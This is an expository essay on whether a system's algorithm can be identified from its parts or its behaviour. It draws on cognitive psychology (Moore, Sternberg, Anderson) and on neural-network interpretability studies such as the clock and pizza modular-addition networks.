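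Finding a small sufficient circuit remains intractable even for networks with few layers. Adolfi and colleagues ruled out efficient approximation methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, as well as several that are allowed to fail occasionally. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) had earlier used a more abstract model of neural circuits and found a related search problem to be even harder.

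The difference between the table's two columns resembles Creel's objection about single paths. A researcher can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it and comparing its output with the network's, but checking it on all inputs may require trying far more cases than anyone has time for. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that match a network on test data sometimes fail on other inputs.

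The tractable search for a sufficient circuit starts with the whole network and removes neurons one at a time. If the output with every neuron removed differs from the original, it must change at some step. The circuit just before the first change is sufficient, and the neuron whose removal causes that change is a breaking point. The search takes no more steps than there are neurons, but the circuit it finds may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues published an automated method that discards components whose removal makes little difference. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this method is well suited to finding circuits of this kind but unlikely to find minimal ones.

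Removing neurons one at a time can also miss a simpler circuit. Suppose a network outputs 5, and one neuron adds 10 to the output while another subtracts 10. Removing the first gives −5 and removing the second gives 15, so both look essential. But removing both leaves the output at 5.

All of these hardness results concern the worst case, which can be a poor guide to practice. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) discusses a famous example, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest's 1992 proof that training a network of three threshold neurons is NP-complete. Engineers now routinely train networks with billions of weights. This doesn't contradict the proof, which only rules out a method guaranteed to work efficiently on every set of examples, and engineers don't need that guarantee.

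Trained networks may also have regularities that make their circuits easier to find than in the worst case, and engineers can encourage this, as OpenAI did by forcing most of a model's weights to zero. Adolfi and colleagues accept the possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing search methods often give conflicting or unfaithful circuits. That evidence is weaker than they suggest, since flaws in the methods could also cause these failures. They are more optimistic about other approaches. Some of the tasks for given inputs can be translated into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing programs often handle well in practice. Checking how well a network withstands the loss of neurons also becomes feasible if researchers limit the check to a small group of them.

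Even an ideal search program would return only a list of neurons and their connections, like the 6502's wiring diagram. Someone would still have to work out what the neurons compute together.

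## How far do behaviour and other overall properties identify the algorithm?

Finding a system's algorithm by studying its parts is hard, so it would be convenient to identify the algorithm from the system's outputs, its mistakes or the time it takes.

Outputs alone don't identify an algorithm, since the loop and the formula both give the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. Any function a computer can calculate has infinitely many algorithms, if only because a programmer can always add a step and then undo it. The mathematician Edward Moore worked out exactly how much outside testing can reveal about simple machines.

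### Moore's sealed boxes

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Moore imagined an experimenter who sends inputs to a machine in a sealed box and watches its outputs. The machine has a finite number of internal states, each with a fixed output. A fixed rule determines the next state from the current state and the input.

Suppose one machine has two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even". An input of 1 switches the state and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. The machine outputs 0 in "even" and 1 in "odd", so its output shows whether it has received an odd number of 1s. Another machine has four states, numbered 0 to 3. Each input of 1 moves it to the next state, or from state 3 back to state 0. It outputs 0 in states 0 and 2, and 1 in states 1 and 3.

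| | Start | Input 1 | Input 1 | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State of the two-state machine | even | odd | even | even | odd | even |
| State of the four-state machine | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Output of both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four-state machine counts 1s, starting again after every fourth, while the two-state machine doesn't count. No sequence of inputs can distinguish them. Moore proved that when a machine can get from any of its states to any other, exactly one smallest machine, ignoring the names of the states, behaves the same way. The experimenter can hope to find this smallest machine, but can't learn whether it is the one in the box.

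Moore also proved that no finite experiment can rule out every machine that behaves differently. A machine could report odd and even correctly for 1,000 inputs and then output 0 from then on. It would need over a thousand states to count the inputs, so an experimenter who knew that the box had at most ten states could exclude it. If two machines with known starting states ever give different outputs, they do so on some input sequence shorter than their combined number of states. But people seldom know a limit on the number of states in a brain, and for a large neural network the limit would be far too high to help.

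A machine's behaviour does, however, reveal the minimum set of distinctions it must keep track of. Any machine that behaves like these two must be in different states after an odd and an even number of 1s, because its outputs differ.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Psychologists have the same problem with the brain. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weakly equivalent procedures, which give the same outputs for the same inputs, from strongly equivalent ones, which also produce those outputs in the same way. The philosopher Buller defines strong equivalence more exactly in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. Each state that a system passes through in one procedure must have exactly one counterpart in the other, and whenever one state leads to another, the first state's counterpart must lead to the second's.

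Read literally, this definition works in only one direction for Moore-style machines. We can match states 0 and 2 of the four-state machine to "even" and states 1 and 3 to "odd", and every step will correspond. But we can't match the two-state machine to the four-state one in the same way, because "even" would need two counterparts. Buller presumably intends the matching to be one-to-one, in which case the machines are only weakly equivalent.

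Buller takes an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. Someone who saw only the first five outputs would have thought the computer was copying its input. A better guess is that it calculates (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n, which correctly predicts 727 for an input of 7. Then the programmer reveals that the last step adds 2n − n instead of n.

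Flanagan suggests that we should probably accept both descriptions as explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that the two descriptions make incompatible claims about the states between input and output, so at most one can be true of this computer. Accepting both is reasonable if we only want to predict outputs, but Buller is right if we want to know which algorithm the computer runs.

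### Errors, reports and running times

Pylyshyn proposed that psychologists could test a model of, say, mental arithmetic by comparing two rankings of problems by difficulty. One ranking would use people's errors or the time they took, and the other would use the number of steps the model took. Psychologists would reject the model if the rankings disagreed.

Errors can be very informative. A child who writes 51 − 29 = 38 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and certainly hasn't followed the textbook method correctly. Buller points out that errors can't help us choose between models that already match everything a person does, because errors are outputs too. But few models match that much, so in practice errors eliminate many candidates. They still don't identify a single procedure, since the child could have worked through the columns in either direction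 and written 38.

Psychologists can also ask people to describe their thinking. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that participants in an experiment reported the same influences on their thinking as were predicted by people who had only read about the experiment. The participants were probably giving plausible theories about themselves, much as Claude described the schoolbook method of addition when it had added in another way. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that people can report on thinking that they deliberately attend to. But, as Buller notes, someone who accurately reports noticing that a rule of logic applies hasn't said which smaller steps led them to notice.

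Running time can distinguish procedures that always give the same answer, as it does with the loop and the formula. But a model can predict running time only if it includes how long its steps take. A paper on the *place of time in cognition* (2020) points out that many psychological models leave these durations out. A model of how people sort things into categories, for example, may not specify how long each judgement takes.

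Suppose people take longer to solve problem A than problem B. A model that needs more steps for A seems to fit, and a rival that needs more steps for B seems to fail. But a supporter of the rival model can reply that the brain performs the steps for B faster. Buller accepts that this reply seems weak once many people have solved both problems many times, always with the same result. But it seems weak only because we assume that steps of the same kind always take about the same time. Buller argues that this assumption is justified only if each type of computational step corresponds to a type of brain state, and concludes that psychologists must study the procedure and the brain together.

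This claim is slightly too strong. The comparison requires steady durations, and physically different processes can have the same duration, just as two chips of different design can add at the same speed. Still, we can't infer an algorithm from times without some assumption about what goes on inside the system.

### One at a time or all at once?

The best-known attempt to identify an algorithm from behaviour is an experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966. He showed people lists of one to six digits, waited two seconds, and then showed them a single digit and asked whether it had been on the list. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response. This suggested a serial search, in which people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time.

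If people stopped when they found a match, they would check only about half the list on average before answering "yes", so the times for "yes" would rise half as fast with the length of the list as the times for "no". But both rose at the same rate, and the digit's position on the list made no difference. Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list, even after finding the digit. Buller cites this as a warning against choosing a procedure just because it is the most efficient.

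But a parallel search, in which people make all the comparisons at once, can produce the same times. Suppose the comparisons share a fixed amount of mental capacity. With four digits, each comparison runs at a quarter of full speed, so all four finish after 152 milliseconds, the same time as four comparisons made one after another at 38 milliseconds each. *Cognitive Architectures*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, uses Sternberg's experiment to show how psychologists with the same research strategy can infer different processes from the same results.

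In the early 1970s, the mathematical psychologist James Townsend showed that the match can be exact even if the comparisons vary randomly in length. Suppose that in the serial search each comparison has a constant chance v of ending in any very short unit of time, and that people go through the digits in random order. In the parallel search, the k unfinished comparisons share the capacity equally, so each has a chance v/k of ending. The chance that one of them ends is k × v/k = v, the same as in the serial search. In both searches, each remaining digit is equally likely to be the next one finished. The two searches therefore produce the same distribution of response times, and collecting more data of this kind would never distinguish them.

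### Anderson's proof

The psychologist John Anderson made a much more general argument in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978). Psychologists were then debating whether people store what they see as something like pictures or as propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson argued that a claim about a representation can't be tested by itself, because its predictions also depend on the processes that operate on the representation, and a change in those processes can make up for a change in the representation.

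The proof starts with any model that encodes what a person sees as an internal representation I, changes I into another representation J by a process T, and turns J into a response by a process D. Now choose another format in which every representation has its own counterpart. Let f be the rule that translates from the old format to the new one, and f⁻¹ the rule that translates back. Both must be rules that a computer could carry out. A new model can then use these processes:

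- T* = f T f⁻¹, which translates back into the old format, applies T, and translates the result into the new format
- D* = D f⁻¹, which translates back and applies D

Since T changes I into J, T* changes f(I) into f(J), and D* then gives the same response as D. At every step, the new model's state corresponds to the old model's state. If each step also takes as long as its counterpart in the old model, the two models have the same reaction times.

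Anderson applied this to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, who showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or mirror-reversed. People took longer when the letter was further from upright, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. Anderson's picture model represents the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares. It turns the grid by a small angle at a time until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid. The propositional model represents the letter as a list of statements giving its lines, their lengths and their angles, and repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers that give the orientation. Both models need more steps for a larger tilt. Pylyshyn (1979) made the same objection to a psychologist who thought such results put picture-like rotation "beyond any reasonable doubt".

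Anderson stresses that the proof guarantees only that some suitable process exists, and that there is often a simpler one than translating everything into pictures, rotating them and translating them back. A model that did all that would hardly be a rival to the picture theory, but in the letter example the propositional model just changes the angles and never constructs a picture. The timing condition is more of a problem, since the new model might have to work faster than the old one to keep up. Anderson replies that nobody in 1978 knew enough about the brain to rule this out.

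In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replies that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. One of the fallacies Hayes-Roth alleges is the assumption that an invertible function, such as f, relates the states of rival theories. If one format leaves out details that the other keeps, no such function exists, so the proof doesn't apply. Hayes-Roth also argues that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, and that picture-like models appear to have important differences of this sort.

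Anderson's conclusion is also narrower than it seems. The proof shows that behaviour can't reveal the format of the information a system works on, but it doesn't show that behaviour can never distinguish procedures with different steps. The two models in the proof are strongly equivalent by Buller's definition, because every state in one has a single counterpart in the other and their steps correspond. Anderson shares the feeling that the distinction between such models is almost meaningless. Being unable to identify the format is still a serious limit for anyone who follows Marr in treating representation and algorithm as one level.

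Anderson suggested looking beyond behaviour to physiology, simplicity and efficiency, but expected little from them. Simplicity favours a single format for all information, while efficiency favours separate formats for visual, verbal and abstract information, because well-designed systems usually have special formats for the kinds of data they handle often. Anderson mainly advised building a model that accounted for the known results, which nobody had yet done for imagery, without worrying whether it was the only one. An experiment that refuted the model would also refute every model equivalent to it.

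### Experiments that can separate the two searches

Townsend thought that serial and parallel theories could sometimes be told apart. When an experiment varies only the length of a list, it is too easy to make both kinds of theory predict the same results, but better experiments make this harder. In one design, which Townsend and Georgie Nozawa developed in 1995, people have to check two things, such as whether there is a dot in either of two places. The experimenters vary the difficulty of each check separately, for instance by making one dot bright and the other dim.

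Suppose an easy check takes 100 milliseconds and a hard one takes 200. The last column below gives the time with two hard checks, minus twice the time with one hard check, plus the time with none.

| Procedure | Both easy | One hard | Both hard | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time, checking both | 200 | 300 | 400 | 0 |
| Both at once, waiting for both | 100 | 200 | 200 | −100 |
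| Both at once, answering after the first to finish | 100 | 100 | 200 | +100 |

The sign of the contrast distinguishes the three procedures, and under fairly general conditions it still does when the durations vary randomly. The experimenters never observe the checks directly, but they have to assume that making one check harder doesn't affect how long the other takes.

Shared capacity violates this assumption. If both checks draw on the same capacity, a hard check uses it for longer and delays the other. When all the capacity is always in use, the last check finishes when the total work is done, after 200, 300 or 400 milliseconds. The contrast is then 0, and the parallel procedure again looks serial. The design can therefore identify the procedure only if the experimenter already knows something about how the parts affect each other.

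### LIME

Computer scientists also try to explain systems without looking inside them. LIME, a program that Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains individual decisions by a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories. To explain why a classifier labelled an email as spam, LIME makes hundreds or thousands of copies of the email with random words deleted, and records how the classifier responds to each. It then fits a simple linear model to these responses, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The explanation is a short list of the words that matter most in this model.

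Creel discusses a medical version that might explain a flu diagnosis by listing sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. She counts this as a type of functional transparency because it supplies the parts of the algorithm used in a particular decision. Yet she says that the diagnostic system never builds a linear model. It weighs hundreds or thousands of tiny factors that don't correspond to symptoms on a doctor's list.

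These two claims are hard to reconcile. LIME uses only the classifier's responses, so two classifiers that ran different algorithms but always gave the same responses would get the same explanation, apart from chance differences in sampling. Near n = 100, a similar method would fit the same straight line, with a slope of about 100.5, to both the loop and the formula, although neither program ever multiplies by 100.5. LIME's local summary of the function can still be valuable. In Creel's example, a system treats toe injuries as a sign of short-sightedness, and a doctor would notice this at once in LIME's list. But the list partly identifies the algorithm only by ruling out algorithms that would respond differently.

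### From successful behaviour to a model of the world

Some recent theorems support stronger conclusions from behaviour. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt studied an agent that keeps choosing well when its environment changes in many different ways. They proved that the agent's choices under all these changes are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment, showing which variables affect which and how strongly. The closer the choices are to the best possible, the more accurate the model. The theorem covers tasks where the agent's decision doesn't alter the parts of the environment that determine how good the decision was.

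In 2025 Richens, Everitt and colleagues extended the approach to agents that pursue goals over many steps. In a simplified example, pushing a door opens it 70% of the time. We ask an agent to push it 100 times, and to bet beforehand on whether it will open more than r times. A competent agent will bet on "more" when r is 50 and against it when r is 90, and will switch at about 70. We can infer the agent's estimate of the probability from where it switches. With enough questions like this, we can recover how likely each action is to lead to each result. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that only looks one step ahead, which may not need such knowledge.

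These results rule out any explanation in which a system succeeds across very varied tasks while carrying no information about how its environment works. But the reconstruction uses only the agent's choices, so it gives the same result for any two agents that make the same choices. A system that only looked up the right choice for each goal in an enormous table would pass the test. The theorems show that the agent carries the information, but not where it is stored or whether the agent consults it in the form of a model. Moore's example is a much simpler case of the same point, since every machine in it has to distinguish odd from even.

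### Laws of the whole network

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about overall properties for a different reason. They argue that a theory of how neural networks train is emerging, which they propose to call "learning mechanics". Like the physics of gases, which doesn't track every particle, it mostly describes coarse averages. They think the main obstacle is complexity, not opacity, since researchers can measure every weight and activation and know the exact rule that updates the weights.

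They point to simple laws that researchers have already found. According to neural scaling laws, a network's error falls predictably as the network and its training data grow, so engineers can estimate a large model's performance from smaller ones. Another pattern involves the curvature of the loss, which is roughly how sharply the error rises when the weights move away from a low point. During training with a fixed step size, the curvature often climbs to about 2 divided by the step size and then stays near that value.

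These laws apply to networks trained on very different tasks, so we can use them without knowing what a network has learned, but we can't use them to identify its algorithm. Simon and colleagues don't claim that we can. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability (the study of networks' inner workings) to biology, and expect the two fields to help each other.

They do want the theory to cover a network's internal representations and final weights as well as its performance. Knowing how a system was trained could then narrow down possibilities that its behaviour leaves open. Deep linear networks, a simple case that researchers can already solve mathematically, give an example. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and has learned to multiply by 6. Its behaviour shows only that ab = 6, so the weights could be 2 and 3, 1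 and 6, or infinitely many other pairs. But when gradient descent takes very small steps, a² − b² stays almost constant throughout training. If both weights started close to zero, they must end up with the same sign and almost the same size, about 2.45.

This identifies the weights, apart from their sign, without anyone looking at them. The gain is modest, because every one of these pairs multiplies twice, and few people would call them different algorithms. Nobody can yet calculate in this way what training produces in networks that learn more complicated procedures. Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to break down for many small or handcrafted networks, whose algorithms are often the easiest to find by looking inside.

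## Can two networks share their visible features and run different algorithms?

Small networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where the count starts over after 12, have become a standard test case for finding algorithms inside a network. Two of these networks can get every sum right and store the numbers in almost the same pattern, yet some researchers have concluded that they run different algorithms. Others have replied that they run the same one.

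### Adding on a clock

Five hours after 10 o'clock, a clock shows 3. This is addition modulo 12, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 12. Any other number can replace 12; for example, 40 + 30 modulo 59 is 11. A network trained on this task takes in two numbers, scores every possible answer, and outputs the one with the highest score.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon got all of those right, but it took about 10,000 passes through them before it could add nearly all the other pairs. The researchers then worked out the procedure it had learned. On a 12-hour clock, the procedure would go like this:

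1. Place each number on a circle. Each hour is worth an angle w of 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. The network stores a number a as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. Add the angles. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of a+b from those of a and b: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). For 10 and 5 the angle is 450°, which is 90° after a full turn, the position of 3.
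3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)). The right answer, 3, scores 1, while 4 scores 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are 3.2° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Consecutive numbers are 14 places apart on one circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart on the others. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

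Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the network's embeddings, the lists of values it learns for each input number. They also found combinations of neurons whose activity closely followed cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) for each of the five circles. A sum of terms like the one in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, but removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it. The procedure had developed gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still low, so accuracy was a poor guide to what the network was learning.

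### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this procedure the clock algorithm and described a second one, the pizza algorithm. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. The first had ordinary attention. This passes on information from each input with a weight that depends on the inputs, so it can in effect multiply one input by another. In the second, they fixed the weights so that every input always counted equally. Both networks reached full accuracy and arranged the numbers in almost perfect circles.

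The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle, which gives the midpoint of the line between them. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 5 is halfway from the centre to the 3. The midpoint of 11 and 7, which also add up to 6 on the clock, is halfway from the centre to the 9. Every pair that adds up to 6 has its midpoint on the line through 3 and 9, and every other answer has its own line. The network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

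To turn the line into an answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle, because doubling takes the directions of both 3 and 9 (90° and 270°) to 180°, the position of 6. Ordinary neurons can't easily multiply two inputs, but they can easily compute absolute values, so the network can use |cos t| − |sin t|, which roughly equals cos 2t for any angle t.

The two algorithms give these scores to a candidate c:

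- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It depends only on how far apart the two numbers are, so the output is weaker for some pairs than for others, even when the answer is the same.

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Right answer | Its score from the clock | Its score from the pizza |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
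| 3 + 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 12 + 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, but they add up to 8, so a single pizza can't distinguish the two sums. The network solves this by using several circles, since numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with just one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. The clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

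Two measurements distinguished the networks. One, "gradient symmetricity", compares how a score responds to a small change in the first number's embedding with how it responds to the same change in the second's. If the network adds the two embeddings, the responses are identical. If it multiplies their coordinates, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other. The pizza network scored 99% on this measure and the clock network 33%.

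"Distance irrelevance" uses only the network's score for the right answer. It groups the sums by the difference between their two numbers and measures how much the score varies within each group relative to its variation overall. A low value means that the difference accounts for most of the variation, as the pizza formula predicts. The value was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

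A good fit to a formula is weaker evidence of a network's algorithm than it seems. When Zhong and colleagues tested one circle of the pizza network at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, but the clock formula accounted for about 75%. A researcher who had considered only the clock might have taken the 75% as a sign of a noisy clock.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate levels of attention. Most networks with circular embeddings used the clock algorithm at high attention and the pizza algorithm at low attention, with a fairly sharp change between the two. Wider networks needed more attention to use the clock algorithm, and some networks seemed to use both algorithms, each on different circles. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and about a tenth of the deeper ones had circular embeddings. The rest arranged the numbers along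 lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later work.

### Matrices or cosets?

Clock arithmetic is an example of a group, which is a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, where every combination can be undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group, because doing one shuffle after another always has the same result as a single shuffle from the set. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) defines the general task as predicting the result of combining any two members of a group.

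Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks solve every such task with a generalised version of the clock. On this account, the network stores each member of the group as a matrix, a square table of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the members they represent. It multiplies the matrices for a and b by the matrix that undoes the candidate answer c, then adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the result. This total is highest when c is right. In clock arithmetic the matrices are rotations, and the total is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the clock's score.

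Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same experimental setup and concluded that the networks use cosets instead of multiplying matrices. For card shuffles, a coset is a set such as "all the shuffles that move the top card to third place". A network scores a candidate answer by counting, in effect, how many of these sets contain both the candidate and the right answer.

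Shuffles of five cards show how hard it is to tell these accounts apart by their scores. We can write each shuffle as a 5-by-5 matrix of 0s and 1s that records where each card goes. The networks score each candidate c for the result of combining shuffles a and b. If we multiply the matrices for a and b by the matrix that undoes c, the diagonal of the product adds up to the number of cards that c puts in the right place. Counting the cosets that c shares with the right answer gives the same number. Both methods give 5 if c is right and 2 if c gets only two cards right. They give the same score to every candidate for every pair of shuffles, although their intermediate steps differ.

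Some evidence from inside the networks was ambiguous too. Stander and colleagues found that the weights were concentrated in the mathematical pattern that the matrix account predicts. But values that stay constant across a coset produce the same pattern, so both teams could point to this feature in the same kind of network. Stander and colleagues found no sign of the matrices themselves in the weights, and the matrix account failed because it required a further step that the network didn't carry out.

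The coset account also has gaps. It says that each neuron adds one value for the first shuffle to another for the second, and that the values cancel when the combined shuffle belongs to the neuron's coset. When they don't cancel, the neuron raises the scores of shuffles outside the coset. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, point out that many choices of values would cancel in the right cases. Some would also nearly cancel in many of the wrong cases, and a network that used them would perform badly. The account doesn't explain how we know that the network's values avoid this problem. It also leaves out the constant that each neuron adds to its input. So it may correctly identify the cosets that a network uses without explaining why the network is accurate.

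### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They based this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, the answer to 10 + 5 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3, so it must be 3, 6, 9 or 12. It also leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so it must be 3, 7 or 11, and only 3 is on both lists.

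This works because 12 is 3 times 4, but 59 and 113 are prime, so they can't be split this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks do something similar with approximate sets. Each neuron is active for a band of numbers that are close together on its circle. The bands on any one circle leave many possible answers, but each circle orders the numbers differently, so only the right answer fits well on all of them. The researchers proved that the number of circles needed to clearly separate the right answer from the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the numbers of circles in their trained clocks and pizzas fit a logarithmic curve. When they replaced the neurons with idealised waves, networks trained in many different ways kept their full accuracy.

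A network with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings fits this description less well. It uses all the available frequencies, whose number is about half the modulus. Adding a layer or letting the network learn its embeddings reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

At this point, they still accepted that clocks and pizzas were very different circuits, comparing them to two programs that run the same search procedure but store their data differently. Seven months later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that even this difference mostly disappears on closer inspection.

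Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a clock network and a pizza network from Zhong's team and looked at what the neurons receive after the attention step. If attention had added the angles, as in the clock account, all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point of a circle. Instead, the inputs to the neurons formed a filled disc in both networks, as they would if the two points had just been added together. The researchers also proved that if each neuron receives one wave from a and one from b, then under fairly mild conditions the inputs form either a disc or a torus (the surface of a doughnut), and can't form the circle that the clock algorithm would produce.

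This is good evidence against the claim that attention completes the addition by itself. It is weaker evidence against the clock itself, because Nanda and colleagues found the waves for a+b in the neurons' outputs, and their account allowed attention and neurons to share the computation. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still found differences on the measurements that first separated the two types. They rated the difference in gradient symmetricity as very strong and the difference in distance irrelevance as moderate, although the two types overlapped and neither measure always distinguished them. They also found that a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention receive a combined wave for a+b. Attention therefore seems to do part of the multiplication, and the two types differ in degree.

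Their broader claim is that all the networks they studied approximate the same map from the torus to the circle, but split it up differently. This is true but doesn't settle whether the networks run the same algorithm. A pair of numbers on a clock corresponds to a point on the torus and their sum to a point on the circle, so the map is just modular addition. People usually call different ways of splitting a function into steps different algorithms. The split also changes what a network has to do. A disc is a flattened torus, and the flattening moves 12 + 6 and 1 + 7 onto the same point, so a network that uses discs, unlike one that uses a torus, has to separate them with its other circles.

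In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) later trained networks that have no attention and take in the two numbers through separate weights. These networks had a distance irrelevance of 0.98 to 0.99, well above the 0.6 that Zhong's team had used to separate clocks from pizzas. A high value therefore can't show that attention is multiplying the inputs. It may only show that the network doesn't add the two points together before its first layer of neurons.

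Sager and colleagues also varied how the training procedure distributed its corrections among the neurons. With the usual method, a network used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in its first layer, and with an equalised method about 254. They consider the algorithm the same because both networks passed the same checks for the circle procedure and none of the checks found the pizza algorithm. But networks that spread the work across more neurons were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons, while more concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast. The clock formula by itself classified every new pair correctly, but it accounted for only 57% of the variation in the scores of the usual networks and 42% in the equalised ones.

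### When are two algorithms the same?

One strict standard counts two procedures as the same only if their states can be matched one to one. By this standard, an ideal clock and an ideal pizza with one circle each are different algorithms. The clock is in the same state after combining 3 + 3 as after combining 1 + 5, because it keeps only the sum. The pizza is in two different states, because the midpoints of the two pairs are at different distances from the centre. The clock's single state can't be matched one to one with the pizza's two.

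By this standard, though, almost any change to a program's intermediate results produces a new algorithm. In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (2009), Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argued that no relation of sameness sorts programs into separate groups, one for each algorithm, partly because people's judgements differ and depend on what they want to use the algorithm for. If they are right, an algorithm can't be defined as what all the programs that carry it out have in common.

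Strict sameness is hard to apply to the networks with intermediate attention. If A is strictly the same as B, and B is strictly the same as C, then A must be the same as C. We could arrange Zhong's networks in a long series with slightly more attention at each step. Neighbours would hardly differ, so it would be odd to say that the algorithm changes from one to the next. But if it never changes, the pizza algorithm at one end is the same as the clock algorithm at the other.

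Whether the difference between clocks and pizzas matters also depends on what we want to predict. The abstract description is enough to predict how many circles a network will need for a larger modulus. But to predict which sums will fail if a circle is damaged, we need to know which algorithm the network uses, because a pizza, unlike a clock, is weakest on numbers that are opposite each other.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) give a definition that makes the choice of level explicit. They call a description of a network's algorithm an interpretation, and treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They then ask whether two networks share an interpretation without first identifying it.

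The Congruity test makes altered copies of each network, changing only parts that don't affect how it does the task. It then compares a network's internal activity with that of its own altered copy and with that of the other network. Two activity patterns count as similar if a linear formula can convert each into the other. If the networks run the same algorithm, the copy should be the closer match only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the copy is always closer, the score is 0.

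Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six procedures by hand, four that sort the list first and two that look for duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding networks. The test thus reflects how similar two procedures are, which suits cases like the clock and the pizza better than a yes or no. Sun and Toneva didn't apply it to modular addition, so it hasn't settled that dispute.

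They also proved that the level of description has to be fixed in advance. Any network can be described as a single step from input to output, and at that level any two networks with the same outputs match. If matching at some level were enough to make two networks equivalent, having the same algorithm would only mean computing the same function. In the test, the level depends on which parts the researchers change when they make the copies, so they need to know something about each network's structure before they can use the test.

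### The step that distinguished the networks

Researchers couldn't tell the clock and pizza networks apart by their accuracy or their circular embeddings. The networks differed in how they combined the two numbers, and researchers could identify this step without knowing what every neuron did. Sager and colleagues could likewise recognise the circle procedure whether 154 or 254 neurons carried it out.

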